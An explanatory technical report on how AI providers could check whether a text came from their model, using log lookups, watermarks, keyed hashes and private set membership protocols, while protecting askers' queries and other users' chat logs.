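# Verifying whether text came from an AI system without exposing other users' logs

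## What is being asked, and who could be exposed

A person or organisation that holds a text can ask an AI provider whether its model produced the text, and wants a yes or no answer. The provider is the company that runs the language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Because the model runs on computers the provider controls, the provider handles every reply and is better placed than anyone else to recognise one later. The asker may be a court with a disputed document, a newsroom with a leaked memo, a school with an essay or a regulator with a suspicious letter.

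The provider can check the text in two ways. One is a log lookup, which searches stored model outputs from other people's private conversations for the text or something close to it. The other is a test for a statistical watermark, a pattern that the provider builds into the model's word choices and can later detect with a secret key. The watermark test needs no logs, but it often fails on text that someone has rewritten. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

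Tools that classify a text by its style alone would let someone check it without contacting the provider, but they have a poor record. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested one such tool, DetectGPT, on AI-generated continuations of Wikipedia passages. It detected 70.3% of those from a small model but 14.3% of those from a larger one. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, add that style-based detectors may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often than writing by others.

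As an example, a regulator holds a letter of 300 tokens, roughly 225 English words, and suspects that a fraudster had a model write it. The provider produces 1 billion responses a day and keeps each for 30 days, so its logs hold 3 × 10^10 records. These figures are invented but plausible in scale. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) indicates the number of users, though not the number of messages. The table in *LLMs & Privacy*, published by Kagi, which resells access to models, lists 30 days as the usual retention period for developers' traffic at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Retention periods can change abruptly. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including, as the developer Simon Willison noted, supposedly temporary private chats.

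### Three questions that sound like one

"Did your model produce this?" can mean three things, and the same letter can get a different answer to each.

One question is whether the exact text is in the logs. A match means that at least one stored output contains the same characters in the same order. For a long passage, this is strong evidence that the model output those words. It is weaker evidence about who asked for them, since two people can receive the same reply. OpenAI's terms of use, which Synder (2024) quotes in *Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns of Large Language Models*, gave the example of several users asking what colour the sky is. A match is also weak evidence that the model composed the words. A user can paste in her own letter and ask for a spelling check, and the corrected letter is then logged as output. Models also reproduce some training data word for word. Krishna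 and colleagues mention the Gettysburg Address, which a log lookup would attribute to the model if any user had ever asked for it.

Is something close to this text in the logs? The fraudster needs to change only a name or a date to defeat an exact search. The provider therefore looks for a near match, a stored output that is similar to the text without being identical. In the system that Krishna and colleagues built, an encoder turns every stored output into a vector (a list of numbers representing its content) and does the same for the submitted text. The program computes the similarity between the text and each record, takes the highest score, and answers yes if it exceeds a threshold T:

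max over i of sim(text, record i) > T

An unaltered output scores 1.0, while a paraphrase scores lower, and whether it counts as a match depends on the provider's threshold, T. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 15 million stored outputs, with T set so that 1% of human-written texts would wrongly match. They detected 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia.

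A provider can test whether a text carries its model's statistical trace without comparing the text with any record. It measures how closely the word choices match the pattern its key would have produced, and how unlikely such a close match would be in a text from elsewhere. The result points to a model but doesn't identify a user, conversation or date. It also doesn't settle who wrote the text. For example, the watermark in Anthropic's Claude also appears on text that the model only proofread, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

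If the fraudster generated the letter 40 days ago and sent it unchanged, both log searches will find nothing because the record has expired, but the watermark test may well succeed. If he generated it last week and then reworded it heavily, the near-match search is the most likely to find it. A one-line reply such as "The sky is blue" will be in the logs many times and is far too short to carry a detectable watermark. A no to all three questions applies to only one provider, so the letter may still have come from a competitor's model or from one the fraudster ran on his own machine.

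### What each party may want to keep hidden

The regulator's own letter needs protection because it may name victims, and the query itself may reveal an investigation. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which an organisation tests documents in its own custody. It requires that the organisation be able to do this without showing the documents to the provider, since they may contain personal data or confidential information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) likewise has providers treat any text submitted for detection as privacy sensitive.

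The provider has to guard its watermark key and keep its promises to customers about their conversations. It also has a stake in the answer it gives. Luan and colleagues observe that a detection service handles queries about content its operator may prefer not to acknowledge, and they design for a provider that may cheat. A provider may also want to show that a text did not come from its system. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company facing a lawsuit over malicious text could use its stored outputs to prove its innocence.

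The user who may have generated the text could also be exposed. In the example this person is a suspected fraudster, but an employer could make the same query to find the author of an anonymous complaint. A yes to the regulator's question need not include a name, an account or the prompt. Asking for those is a separate request with its own legal conditions.

Everyone else in the logs, by far the largest group, has no connection with the letter and is not consulted. EFF, a digital-rights group that wants the police to need a warrant for chat logs, compares what a single thread can reveal to the contents of a handwritten diary. These users' privacy is already incomplete. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reports that every provider he compared reserves the right for humans to read conversations, and that reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years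 after the user deletes them. Stanford University (2025) reported on a study of six developers, some of which keep chat data indefinitely. A lookup service lets outsiders learn something from the logs too. Krishna and colleagues concede that it "partially exposes" the stored text of all users, even if the asker never sees a record. An asker could submit a guess, such as a sentence about a named person's illness, and learn from a positive answer that somebody had discussed it with the model. Keeping the search itself secret does not prevent this problem, called answer leakage.

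### Tokens, sampling, hashes and keys

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "We regret to", the token "inform" might have a probability of 0.9 and "say" 0.04. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this random sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies.

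How much two responses to the same prompt differ depends on how much real choice the model has, which is called entropy. Suppose the choice amounts to one fair coin flip for every ten tokens. A 300-token letter then involves 30 flips, and two runs of the same prompt would match by chance about once in a billion (2^30) times. With one flip per token, the chance falls to 1 in 2^300. An exact match on a long, freely written letter is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, while stock phrases and short factual answers often repeat. Watermarks also depend on entropy because they are embedded in the model's random choices. Dathathri and colleagues explain that little watermarking is possible when the model would nearly always give the same response.

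A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same text always gives the same code, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the code. A provider can therefore check whether two texts are identical by comparing only their codes. Accidental collisions are no concern with 256-bit codes, because the chance that a new letter shares a code with any of 3 × 10^10 different records is below 1 in 10^66. But a hash can't detect near matches, since even a tiny edit changes the whole code. Those require a fingerprint, a short code computed so that the provider can still match both copies and near copies of a passage.

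Anyone can compute an ordinary hash. If the provider mixes in a secret key, a long random number that only it holds, then only the provider can produce the codes, and they look random to everyone else. Cryptographers call such a keyed function pseudorandom, and many watermarks use one. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, hashes the last four tokens together with the key to produce a seed, a starting value that steers the random draw of the next token. To test a text, the provider recomputes the seeds from the text and the key, scores how well the tokens agree with them, and compares the score with a threshold. It does not need to run the model again or look anything up.

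### How often a test accuses the wrong text

Near-match search and watermark detection both compare a score to a threshold, so both can be wrong by chance. The false positive rate is the share of texts not produced by the model that a test wrongly attributes to it. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but misses more of the model's real output. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%.

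A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts can still be wrong about far more than 1% of the texts it flags. Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 letters, 50 of which came from the model. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 40 of the 50 and 9 or 10 of the other 950, so roughly one flagged letter in five would be a false accusation. Krishna and colleagues, who used the 1% level throughout their experiments, remark that "even 1% is likely too high in practice".

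A detector's actual false positive rate can also differ from its target. Luan and colleagues ran several watermark detectors on a million unwatermarked texts, at a setting that should have produced about ten false positives. Their own scheme produced six, and an older one, SelfHash, produced 136. The error rate is harder to control for log lookups, because no formula links it to the threshold and every additional record adds another chance of a spurious match. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged their Wikipedia-style database from 1 million to 15 million outputs and held the false positive rate at 1%, detection of paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. The regulator's provider has 2,000 times as many records as their largest test. Krishna and colleagues judged that only a provider could run the experiment with billions of records.

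### Four measures, and why a staff search falls short

Four measures allow comparison between methods that otherwise have little in common. Privacy leakage is whatever a party learns beyond the answer it is due, and whatever the answer itself reveals. It includes the asker's text reaching the provider as well as users' records reaching the asker. False attribution is any wrong conclusion that a model, or a user of it, produced a text, whether by chance, misreading or forgery. It is broader than the false positive rate because it includes misreadings of a correct result, as when a regulator concludes that a model composed a text it only processed. Overhead is the storage, computing, network traffic and delay a method requires. Usefulness to oversight is how far an oversight body, meaning a regulator, court, law enforcement agency or accredited researcher with a public task, can act on the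 result. That depends on whether the method works on the texts found in real cases, and on whether the body can check the answer and later defend it to others.

The obvious procedure is for the regulator to email the letter to the provider and for an employee to search the logs. This could be quick. Krishna and colleagues searched 15 million outputs in one second on a laptop-grade processor. At that speed, searching 3 × 10^10 records would take about 33 minutes, and the provider could split the work among many machines. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) suggests that searching stored outputs could be the most accurate approach where the law allows it, and that parties to court proceedings could request access to the database.

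The check exposes the regulator's inquiry, because the provider now has the letter and knows what the regulator is looking into. It can also expose other users. If the exact search finds nothing, the employee turns to near matches, and someone has to open them to see whether they are the same letter. Even if only one record in a billion clears the threshold, that is 30 conversations, most or all of them belonging to people who asked for help with a letter on a similar subject. Krishna and colleagues propose some restraints, such as admitting only trusted askers, limiting the number of queries and returning only a yes or no. These keep outsiders from browsing the logs, but they don't hide the letter from the provider or the 30 conversations from its staff.

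The regulator also has to take the company's reply on trust. It would hear "We found no match" if the letter had never been in the logs, but also if the record had expired, the employee had searched the wrong month, or the company preferred not to be involved. The regulator could settle most of those doubts by demanding the logs and running the search itself, but that would give a government body 3 × 10^10 private records in order to check one letter.

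## Keeping a record of outputs that can be searched

A log lookup can succeed only if the provider saved something about each output when the model wrote it, in a form that a program can search later. Saving the text alone may not be enough. In a July 2026 motion, publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that the company holds ChatGPT outputs in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They quote a sworn statement from May 2025 in which an OpenAI employee said the company had no way to search a large set of decompressed conversations for specific content, and would have to design and maintain a custom system to do it.

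The publishers call that statement false. They say OpenAI already had search tools and a collection of 78 million de-identified conversations. They also say that shortly after the New York Times sued, OpenAI searched its developer logs for passages quoted in the complaint, which would have amounted to a log lookup. An OpenAI spokesperson called the motion's claims "blatantly false allegations", according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

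A provider that plans to check routinely whether text came from its system needs an index, which is a list of codes or numbers computed from the outputs and arranged so that a program can find a match without reading every record. The provider should also record the date, model and product for each entry. Then, if a search finds no match, it can tell the regulator which dates, models and products the search covered.

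### Hashes, fingerprints and embeddings

The smallest index holds one hash for each complete response. To check the regulator's letter, the provider hashes it and looks for that hash in a sorted list. Even with 3 × 10^10 entries, the search takes about 35 comparisons.

A search for an exact hash fails if the text has been edited at all. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the code begins ef537f25. The codes don't show that the sentences are nearly identical. The provider can remove trivial differences before hashing, such as punctuation, capitals and extra spaces, and the two sentences would then match. But this doesn't help if a fraudster changes a name in a letter. Many unedited letters won't match either, because a chatbot's reply often opens with "Here is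 a draft" and closes with an offer to adjust the tone. The fraudster copies only the part in between, so the letter's hash differs from that of the stored response.

Fingerprints of overlapping passages solve this problem. Suppose the provider slides an eight-word window along each response, covering words 1 to 8, then words 2 to 9, and so on. A 225-word letter has 218 windows. The provider hashes each window and, to save space, keeps as fingerprints only the hashes divisible by 11, which leaves about 20. Because this choice depends on the words in the window, not their position, a passage gives the same fingerprints wherever it appears in a longer text. The provider then fingerprints the submitted letter the same way and counts how many fingerprints it shares with each record.

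Changing one word affects at most eight of the 218 windows, so on average the letter loses fewer than one of its 20 fingerprints. If the fraudster replaces a share p of the words at random, each window survives with probability

(1 − p)^8

If a tenth of the words are replaced, eight or nine of the 20 fingerprints should still match. If a quarter are replaced, about two should match, and if half are replaced, usually none will. Real rewriting spreads the changes less evenly. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that human and machine paraphrases tend to keep short runs of words, and even longer fragments, from the original. They were studying watermarks, but such fragments would also leave some fingerprints intact in a long document.

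A single shared fingerprint proves little, since an eight-word phrase such as "please do not hesitate to contact us if" must occur in many letters. The provider should require several matches from the same record, so it has to store a record number with each fingerprint.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Your payment is overdue" and "we have not yet received the money" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

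sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1. With P-SP, the encoder Krishna and colleagues used, pairs of human paraphrases taken from different translations of the same novels scored 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. An embedding can therefore match a letter even after the fraudster has replaced nearly every phrase. But similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording. Two landlords who each ask for a letter about late rent will get letters with similar embeddings, even though neither was copied from the other.

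### What the index costs to store

A SHA-256 hash occupies 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the 3 × 10^10 responses takes about 0.96 terabytes (TB), less than many laptops hold. Twenty fingerprints per response take about 19 TB. The embedding in the table below has 768 numbers of four bytes each, a typical size. The figure for full text scales up an estimate by Krishna and colleagues that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill 5 TB a month, assuming 2 billion visits and 500 tokens per visit. The regulator's provider stores 15 times as many responses.

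| What the provider stores | Bytes per response | Total | Changes it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-response hash | 32 | 0.96 TB | None |
| 20 fingerprints | 640 | 19 TB | Scattered edits, partial copying |
| One embedding | 3,072 | 92 TB | Thorough rewording |
| Full text | 2,500 | 75 TB | Depends on the search method |

A provider can shrink the fingerprint index by keeping only the first 8 bytes of each code. The 6 × 10^11 codes would then take about 5 TB, and an 8-byte record number beside each would add another 5 TB. There are 1.8 × 10^19 possible 8-byte codes, so a fingerprint from an unrelated text would still match a stored one by accident only about once in 30 million tries.

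A company that runs a large language model could easily handle any of these totals. Krishna and colleagues argue that such a company could easily handle the searching too. They estimated that one search through a month of ChatGPT's output would take 130 seconds on a laptop-grade processor, before any optimisation, and expected retrieval to need far less computing than hosting the model.

### How well retrieval finds paraphrased text

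Using stored outputs to detect AI-generated text dates back to a 2023 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference by Krishna and colleagues, who call it the first proof of concept. They first built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, to defeat detectors. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, and users can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. At the strongest setting they tested, which changes roughly 60% of the words and reorders the text, detection of a watermark in GPT-2 XL's answers fell from 100% to 55.8%.

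The study tested two ways of searching stored outputs against this paraphrasing tool. One used P-SP embeddings, which compare meaning, and the other used BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks records by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. On a database of 3,000 answers from the same model, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, BM25 caught 97.8% of the heavily paraphrased answers and P-SP caught 87.7%. Adding answers to the same questions from two other models lowered BM25's rate slightly, to 95.2%, and P-SP's to 75.4%, because a meaning-based search has trouble telling apart several answers to one question. The BM25 results also suggest that even heavy paraphrasing leaves enough distinctive words for an ordinary text search to find.

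The detection rates of 97.3% for books and 80.4% for Wikipedia came from tests on about 2,000 paraphrased passages, using separate databases, each filled by a model trained to continue that kind of text. BM25 again did better than P-SP. Growth in the database lowered detection by almost ten percentage points on Wikipedia but only one on books, perhaps because encyclopaedia entries resemble one another more than passages from novels do. In this respect, business letters may well be more like encyclopaedia entries than novels.

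Short texts are much harder to trace. When Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrased passages to 20 words and searched for them among 2 million records, they found fewer than a quarter. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words. The regulator's letter is easily long enough, but a fraudulent text message might not be.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing by running DIPPER on its own output. The retrieval detector worked well after one round, but its accuracy fell to close to 50% after five if the attacker used the most successful of the rewritten versions. (The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* reports this as a 75% drop, which doesn't match the original account.) The text became only slightly less fluent. Krishna and colleagues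 had objected that repeated rewriting would change a text's meaning too much. That is a problem for a student who needs a correct answer, but less of one for a fraudster, whose letter only has to persuade its victim.

To pick the most successful version, though, the attacker has to test each one against the detector, which is harder if the provider restricts access and limits queries. An attacker without access could still paraphrase five times, but without knowing whether the result evades detection. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that they could easily spoof the detector into attributing human-written text to the model.

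*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), another survey, calls retrieval impractical because it requires a large, up-to-date database of AI-generated text. A university or software firm would struggle to assemble one from outside, but the provider accumulates one by running its service, at least for the outputs it is willing and allowed to keep.

### What the record leaves out

How long an output stays in the logs depends on the product that generated it. OpenAI describes its rules in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A conversation in an ordinary ChatGPT account stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. Inputs and outputs from the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, leave the logs after 30 days. In the Enterprise and Edu versions, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep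 content. Legal duties can override all of these periods.

The invented provider's uniform 30-day retention period is therefore a simplification. If the fraudster used an ordinary account and deleted nothing, the provider might still have his letter a year later, but if he deleted the conversation the day he wrote it, the letter could be gone before the regulator receives the complaint. People with something to hide have the most reason to delete their conversations, so user deletion weakens the record in the cases where an investigator needs it.

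OpenAI offers certain business customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't log their prompts or the model's replies. A log lookup can't cover these customers unless their contracts change. A provider could compute fingerprints before discarding the text, but it would then be retaining information derived from content it had promised not to keep. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it did not have possession, custody or control of Enterprise customers' logs.

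A provider's logs also lack text from competitors' models, and text from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not be in any provider's logs. Krishna and colleagues note that watermarking doesn't solve this problem either, since users of such a model can generate text without the watermark.

A more patient fraudster could ask for the letter a few sentences at a time, pasting what he already has into each new request, so that no single output contains the whole text. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching prompts and outputs joined together. This would also help identify cases where a person wrote a letter herself and asked the model only to correct the spelling, because her draft would appear in the prompt. But it requires indexing users' prompts, in which people describe their illnesses, debts and disputes.

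Another constraint is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. A fraudster could use this right to escape detection. Krishna and colleagues believe that detecting AI-generated text is a sufficient reason to override deletion requests temporarily, and point to exceptions in the regulation such as the one for freedom of expression and information. Because this is an argument by computer scientists rather than a legal ruling, a provider that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities* also warns that the regulation may limit how much a provider can store.

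### When a court orders the logs kept

A court can also make the record larger than the provider intended. A litigation hold is a duty to preserve material that may be evidence in a lawsuit, even if the company would normally have deleted it. A May 2025 order in the New York Times case imposed one on OpenAI. According to OpenAI, it covered API traffic and ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including chats that users had deleted. It did not apply to Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers.

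The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that general duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve the outputs of accounts associated with web domains that the publishers listed. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the older data, and only to meet legal obligations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the parties to the lawsuit were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which can settle claims without a trial.

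Preservation led to the disclosure of user conversations. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million and agreed with OpenAI on 20 million, which OpenAI then resisted handing over. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI produced them in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, the magistrate judge called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in its own litigation, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

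The users in these samples had no part in either dispute. A provider that builds an archive to answer narrow yes-or-no questions can't promise that nobody will ever demand the archive itself. The provider can reduce the exposure by deleting the text on schedule and keeping only the hashes or fingerprints, which aren't readable.

### Why hashed text is not anonymous

Anyone who has the fingerprint index can hash a guess and look for a match, even though the hash function can't be reversed. Suppose a thief obtains the index and wants to know who has discussed a diagnosis with the model. He writes a program that generates eight-word phrases such as "Maria Lopez tested positive for HIV last week", using 10 million names, 100 illnesses and 10 expressions of time. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so he can test all 10^10 phrases in seconds. If a phrase's hash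 appears in the index, some response very probably contained those words.

A hash protects a text only as far as the text is hard to guess. Nobody could recover a long, freely written letter from its whole-response hash by trial, because it has too many possible versions. Stock replies and filled-in templates are easier to recover because they have few. Fingerprints are more vulnerable than whole-response hashes because an attacker can guess eight words at a time. If the provider kept the code for every eight-word window, an attacker who knew seven consecutive words could try 50,000 common words as the eighth, see which one produced a stored code, then move along by one word and repeat until he had recovered much of the response. Keeping only one window in 11 makes this much harder, although a language model that proposes likely continuations would help him fill the gaps.

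An index for log lookups must always give the same hash for the same passage. It therefore can't mix a different random value, called a salt, into each hash, as websites do to protect stored passwords against guessing.

The provider can use a keyed hash, which mixes the same secret key into every code. Without the key, the thief can't compute the codes for phrases he guesses, so he learns almost nothing from the index about what the responses contained, though he may still see which records share a passage. The index takes up the same amount of storage. The protection lasts only while the key remains secret, so the provider should store the key separately from the index, preferably in a hardware module that computes codes without releasing it. Staff with access to that module can still test guesses, and so can a government that compels them to. A keyed hash also doesn't stop outsiders from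 submitting guesses through the lookup service.

The provider can also use keys to make codes expire. If it uses a new key each day and destroys each key after 30 days, the codes made with that key become useless, including any left in forgotten backups. To check the letter, the provider must then compute its 20 fingerprints under each of the 30 current keys, but the resulting 600 lookups take little computation. Deleting a single conversation early is harder because the provider has to know which codes came from it. The record numbers that identify those codes also link each code to a user's conversation for as long as the provider stores the code.

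A keyed hash can't protect embeddings, because it gives similar inputs unrelated codes and so destroys the closeness that the search depends on. The provider can encrypt the embeddings on disk, but an ordinary search program has to decrypt them to compare them, and anyone who obtains the decrypted embeddings can test guesses that are only roughly right. Embeddings are therefore the hardest index to keep safely, although they tolerate rewording best. A keyed hash does protect users when the index stores fingerprints, but the regulator then can't compute the codes for its own letter and would have to show the letter to the provider.

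## Checking a text against hashed records with private set membership

A regulator can hash its own letter, but it needs the provider to compute the keyed code used in the index, and the provider shouldn't see the letter. A private set membership protocol lets the asker learn whether its item is in the provider's set without either side learning anything else about the other's data. A simpler method, which many websites use to check passwords, needs only an ordinary hash but gives both sides less protection.

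### Sending part of a hash

Have I Been Pwned, a site that collects data from security breaches, lets anyone check whether a password has leaked without sending the site the password. Its *API Documentation* describes the procedure. The user's software hashes the password and sends the first five of the hash's 40 characters (20 bits). The site returns the rest of every hash in its collection that starts with those five characters, typically about 800 hashes. The software then checks whether the rest of its own hash is in the list.

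A provider could offer the same service for whole responses. It would sort its 3 × 10^10 hashes by their first 20 bits into 2^20 groups, called buckets, of about 28,600 hashes each. The regulator would send the first 20 bits of the letter's hash, download the matching 0.9 MB bucket and search it on its own computer.

Nobody could reconstruct a letter from a 20-bit prefix, but the provider can use the prefix to confirm a guess. If it suspects that the regulator is asking about a particular letter, perhaps one that a newspaper has printed, it can hash that letter and compare the prefixes. A different letter would match only about one time in a million. The provider can also look for candidates in its own logs. If the letter is an unaltered response from its model, it is one of the 28,600 responses in the bucket, and an employee with access to them could quickly discard everything that isn't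 a letter about money.

Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, measured how much a hash prefix helps an attacker guess a password. The attacker can skip every candidate whose hash begins differently, so q guesses can cover up to q × 2^20 candidates. In the paper's simulation of users with no previously leaked password, an attacker who had seen the prefix guessed 71% of passwords within 1,000 attempts, 12 times the share without it.

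The bucket exposes the provider's users to the regulator. It contains hashes of 28,600 responses, nearly all of them written for other people. The hashes can't be keyed, because the regulator has to compute the same hash itself. The regulator can therefore test guesses against them for as long as it likes without the provider knowing. It could also assemble the entire 0.96 TB index by requesting every prefix.

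Have I Been Pwned publishes a tool that downloads its whole password collection in this way, since the passwords have already leaked. For searches by email address, its terms require users to immediately discard any results that don't match the address they were checking. A provider could put the same clause in its agreement with a regulator, but its users' privacy would then depend on the regulator following it.

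Changing the prefix length only shifts exposure from one side to the other. With 16 bits, the bucket would grow to about 458,000 hashes and 15 MB. With 24 bits, it would shrink to about 1,800 hashes, leaving the provider far fewer candidates to consider.

### Applying a key to a text nobody else sees

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets the regulator obtain the keyed code for its letter without learning the key or showing anyone the letter. *RFC 9497* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues) specifies a version for general use. It relies on a mathematical group, usually the points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number, but there is no practical way to work out the number from the original point and the result.

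The provider chooses a secret number k as its key and computes a code for every text in its records. To check a text x, the two sides then take these steps:

1. The regulator hashes its text to a point, P = H(x).
2. It picks a random number r and sends the provider B = r·P. This is called blinding.
3. The provider multiplies what it received by its key and returns E = k·B = k·r·P.
4. The regulator removes its random number: r⁻¹·E = k·P.
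5. It hashes the text together with this point to get the code F(k, x) = Hash(x, k·P), and looks for that code among the provider's.

For example, with r = 5 and k = 7, the regulator would send 5P, receive 35P and recover 7P. Real keys have about 76 digits.

The provider sees only B. Because r is random, B is equally likely to be any point on the curve (apart from zero), whatever the letter contains. Davidson and colleagues note that the provider could not recover the text even with unlimited computing power, and that it could not recognise the query if it later obtained the letter. The provider doesn't learn the result either, because the regulator makes the comparison. The regulator learns the code for its own letter but nothing about the key. The provider's other codes look random to the regulator, which must send a new query for each new guess. The provider can count and limit these queries.

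The regulator still needs the provider's codes for step 5. Li and colleagues rule out sending a full set of billions of codes to every user of a password service because it would take too much bandwidth, but a single regulator could receive the full set. If the provider cuts each code to 8 bytes, the set takes up 240 GB and grows by 8 GB a day. An unrelated letter would match by accident about once in 600 million tries. The provider would learn only that the regulator had asked about something.

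Handing over a copy carries a risk, because anyone who obtained both the copy and the key could test unlimited guesses. Daily keys reduce this risk, since the regulator's copy then expires along with the provider's. But the regulator has to run its query under all 30 current keys, so the provider performs 30 multiplications instead of one.

A school or newsroom that checks texts only occasionally is unlikely to want to download 240 GB of codes. It could instead send a hash prefix and download one bucket of keyed codes. The provider would again see the prefix, but the asker could no longer test guesses against the bucket without the provider's help.

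### Checking that the provider used the right key

A provider that wanted to avoid a match could multiply B by a different number in step 3. The regulator would then compute a code that matches nothing and conclude that the letter wasn't in the logs.

A verifiable OPRF, or VOPRF, prevents this. The provider publishes a public key K = k·G, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that E = k·B for the same k, which reveals nothing beyond that fact. If the proof fails to verify, the regulator rejects the answer. The regulator must have obtained K in advance, since otherwise the provider could make up a new key for that query.

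The proof covers only the multiplication, so it doesn't show that the provider included every response in the set or sent the right bucket. *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) notes that a dishonest password service could send the wrong bucket and report a leaked password as safe, and suggests regular audits.

Davidson and colleagues also say that nobody had analysed the security of their VOPRF with several keys, or with one proof covering a batch of inputs. The service described here would use both, so its designers should have cryptographers examine that combination before a court relies on it. A partially oblivious version, in which both sides also enter a public value such as the date, could replace the separate daily keys. The provider could then derive every day's codes from one key, but it could no longer make a single day's codes expire by destroying that day's key.

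### Checking many texts at once

Private set intersection extends the method from one item to a list. Each party holds a set, and the asker learns which of its items are also in the other party's set. With an OPRF, the regulator blinds each item with a different random number and sends the blinded items together. For 1,000 letters and 30 daily keys, the provider returns 30,000 points of 32 bytes each, or just under 1 MB. It needs to send only one 64-byte proof per key, however many letters the regulator sends.

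The provider can still see how many items the regulator submitted. Apple's *Password Monitoring* describes a simple way to hide this number. Each device always checks a fixed number of passwords at a time, adding random ones if the user has too few. A regulator could likewise fill every batch to a fixed size with random texts.

Other types of private set intersection compute faster but send much more data. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, rejected these for Google's password checker, partly because they were designed for two parties with large sets of similar size. A regulator with 1,000 letters and a provider with 30 billion records would also have sets of very different sizes.

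### What leaked-password services cost

Nobody appears to have published or deployed a private lookup over stored AI outputs. The closest published system, Luan and colleagues' VOW, uses a VOPRF to test for a watermark. The best evidence on the computing resources a lookup would need therefore comes from leaked-password checking, which uses the same cryptography at a similar scale.

Google's service, which Thomas and colleagues built, combines a 16-bit prefix with an OPRF. It started with over 4 billion leaked username and password pairs, or 3.36 billion without duplicates. Apple's service uses a 15-bit prefix and holds about 1.5 billion passwords. Have I Been Pwned's Pwned Passwords service uses plain hashes, so it is simpler and exposes more. The request rate in the table comes from Hunt's *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*, and Apple's speed comes from *Swift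 at Apple* by Mondello, Shaktawat and colleagues.

| Service | Prefix | Contents of a bucket | Load | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwned Passwords | 20 bits | About 800 plain hashes | Nearly 7,000 requests a second | 32 KB and 220 ms per lookup (2019) |
| Google Password Checkup | 16 bits | About 51,000 keyed codes | 21 million lookups in four weeks | 8.5 s per lookup (median), $0.19 per 1,000 lookups |
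| Apple Password Monitoring | 15 bits | About 46,000 keyed codes | Billions of requests a day | Under 1 ms for 99.9% of requests |

Google's lookups were slow mainly for reasons that wouldn't matter to a regulator. About half of the 8.5 seconds went to a deliberately slow hash, which slows mass guessing, and most of the rest to downloading the bucket. Serving data made up 94% of Google's costs, and shortening the prefix by one bit would have nearly doubled them. At the same prefix length, the AI provider's buckets would be about ten times larger than Google's, so 1,000 lookups would cost about $2 at Google's 2019 prices. Even at 100 times that, cost would not be a good reason to refuse a regulator.

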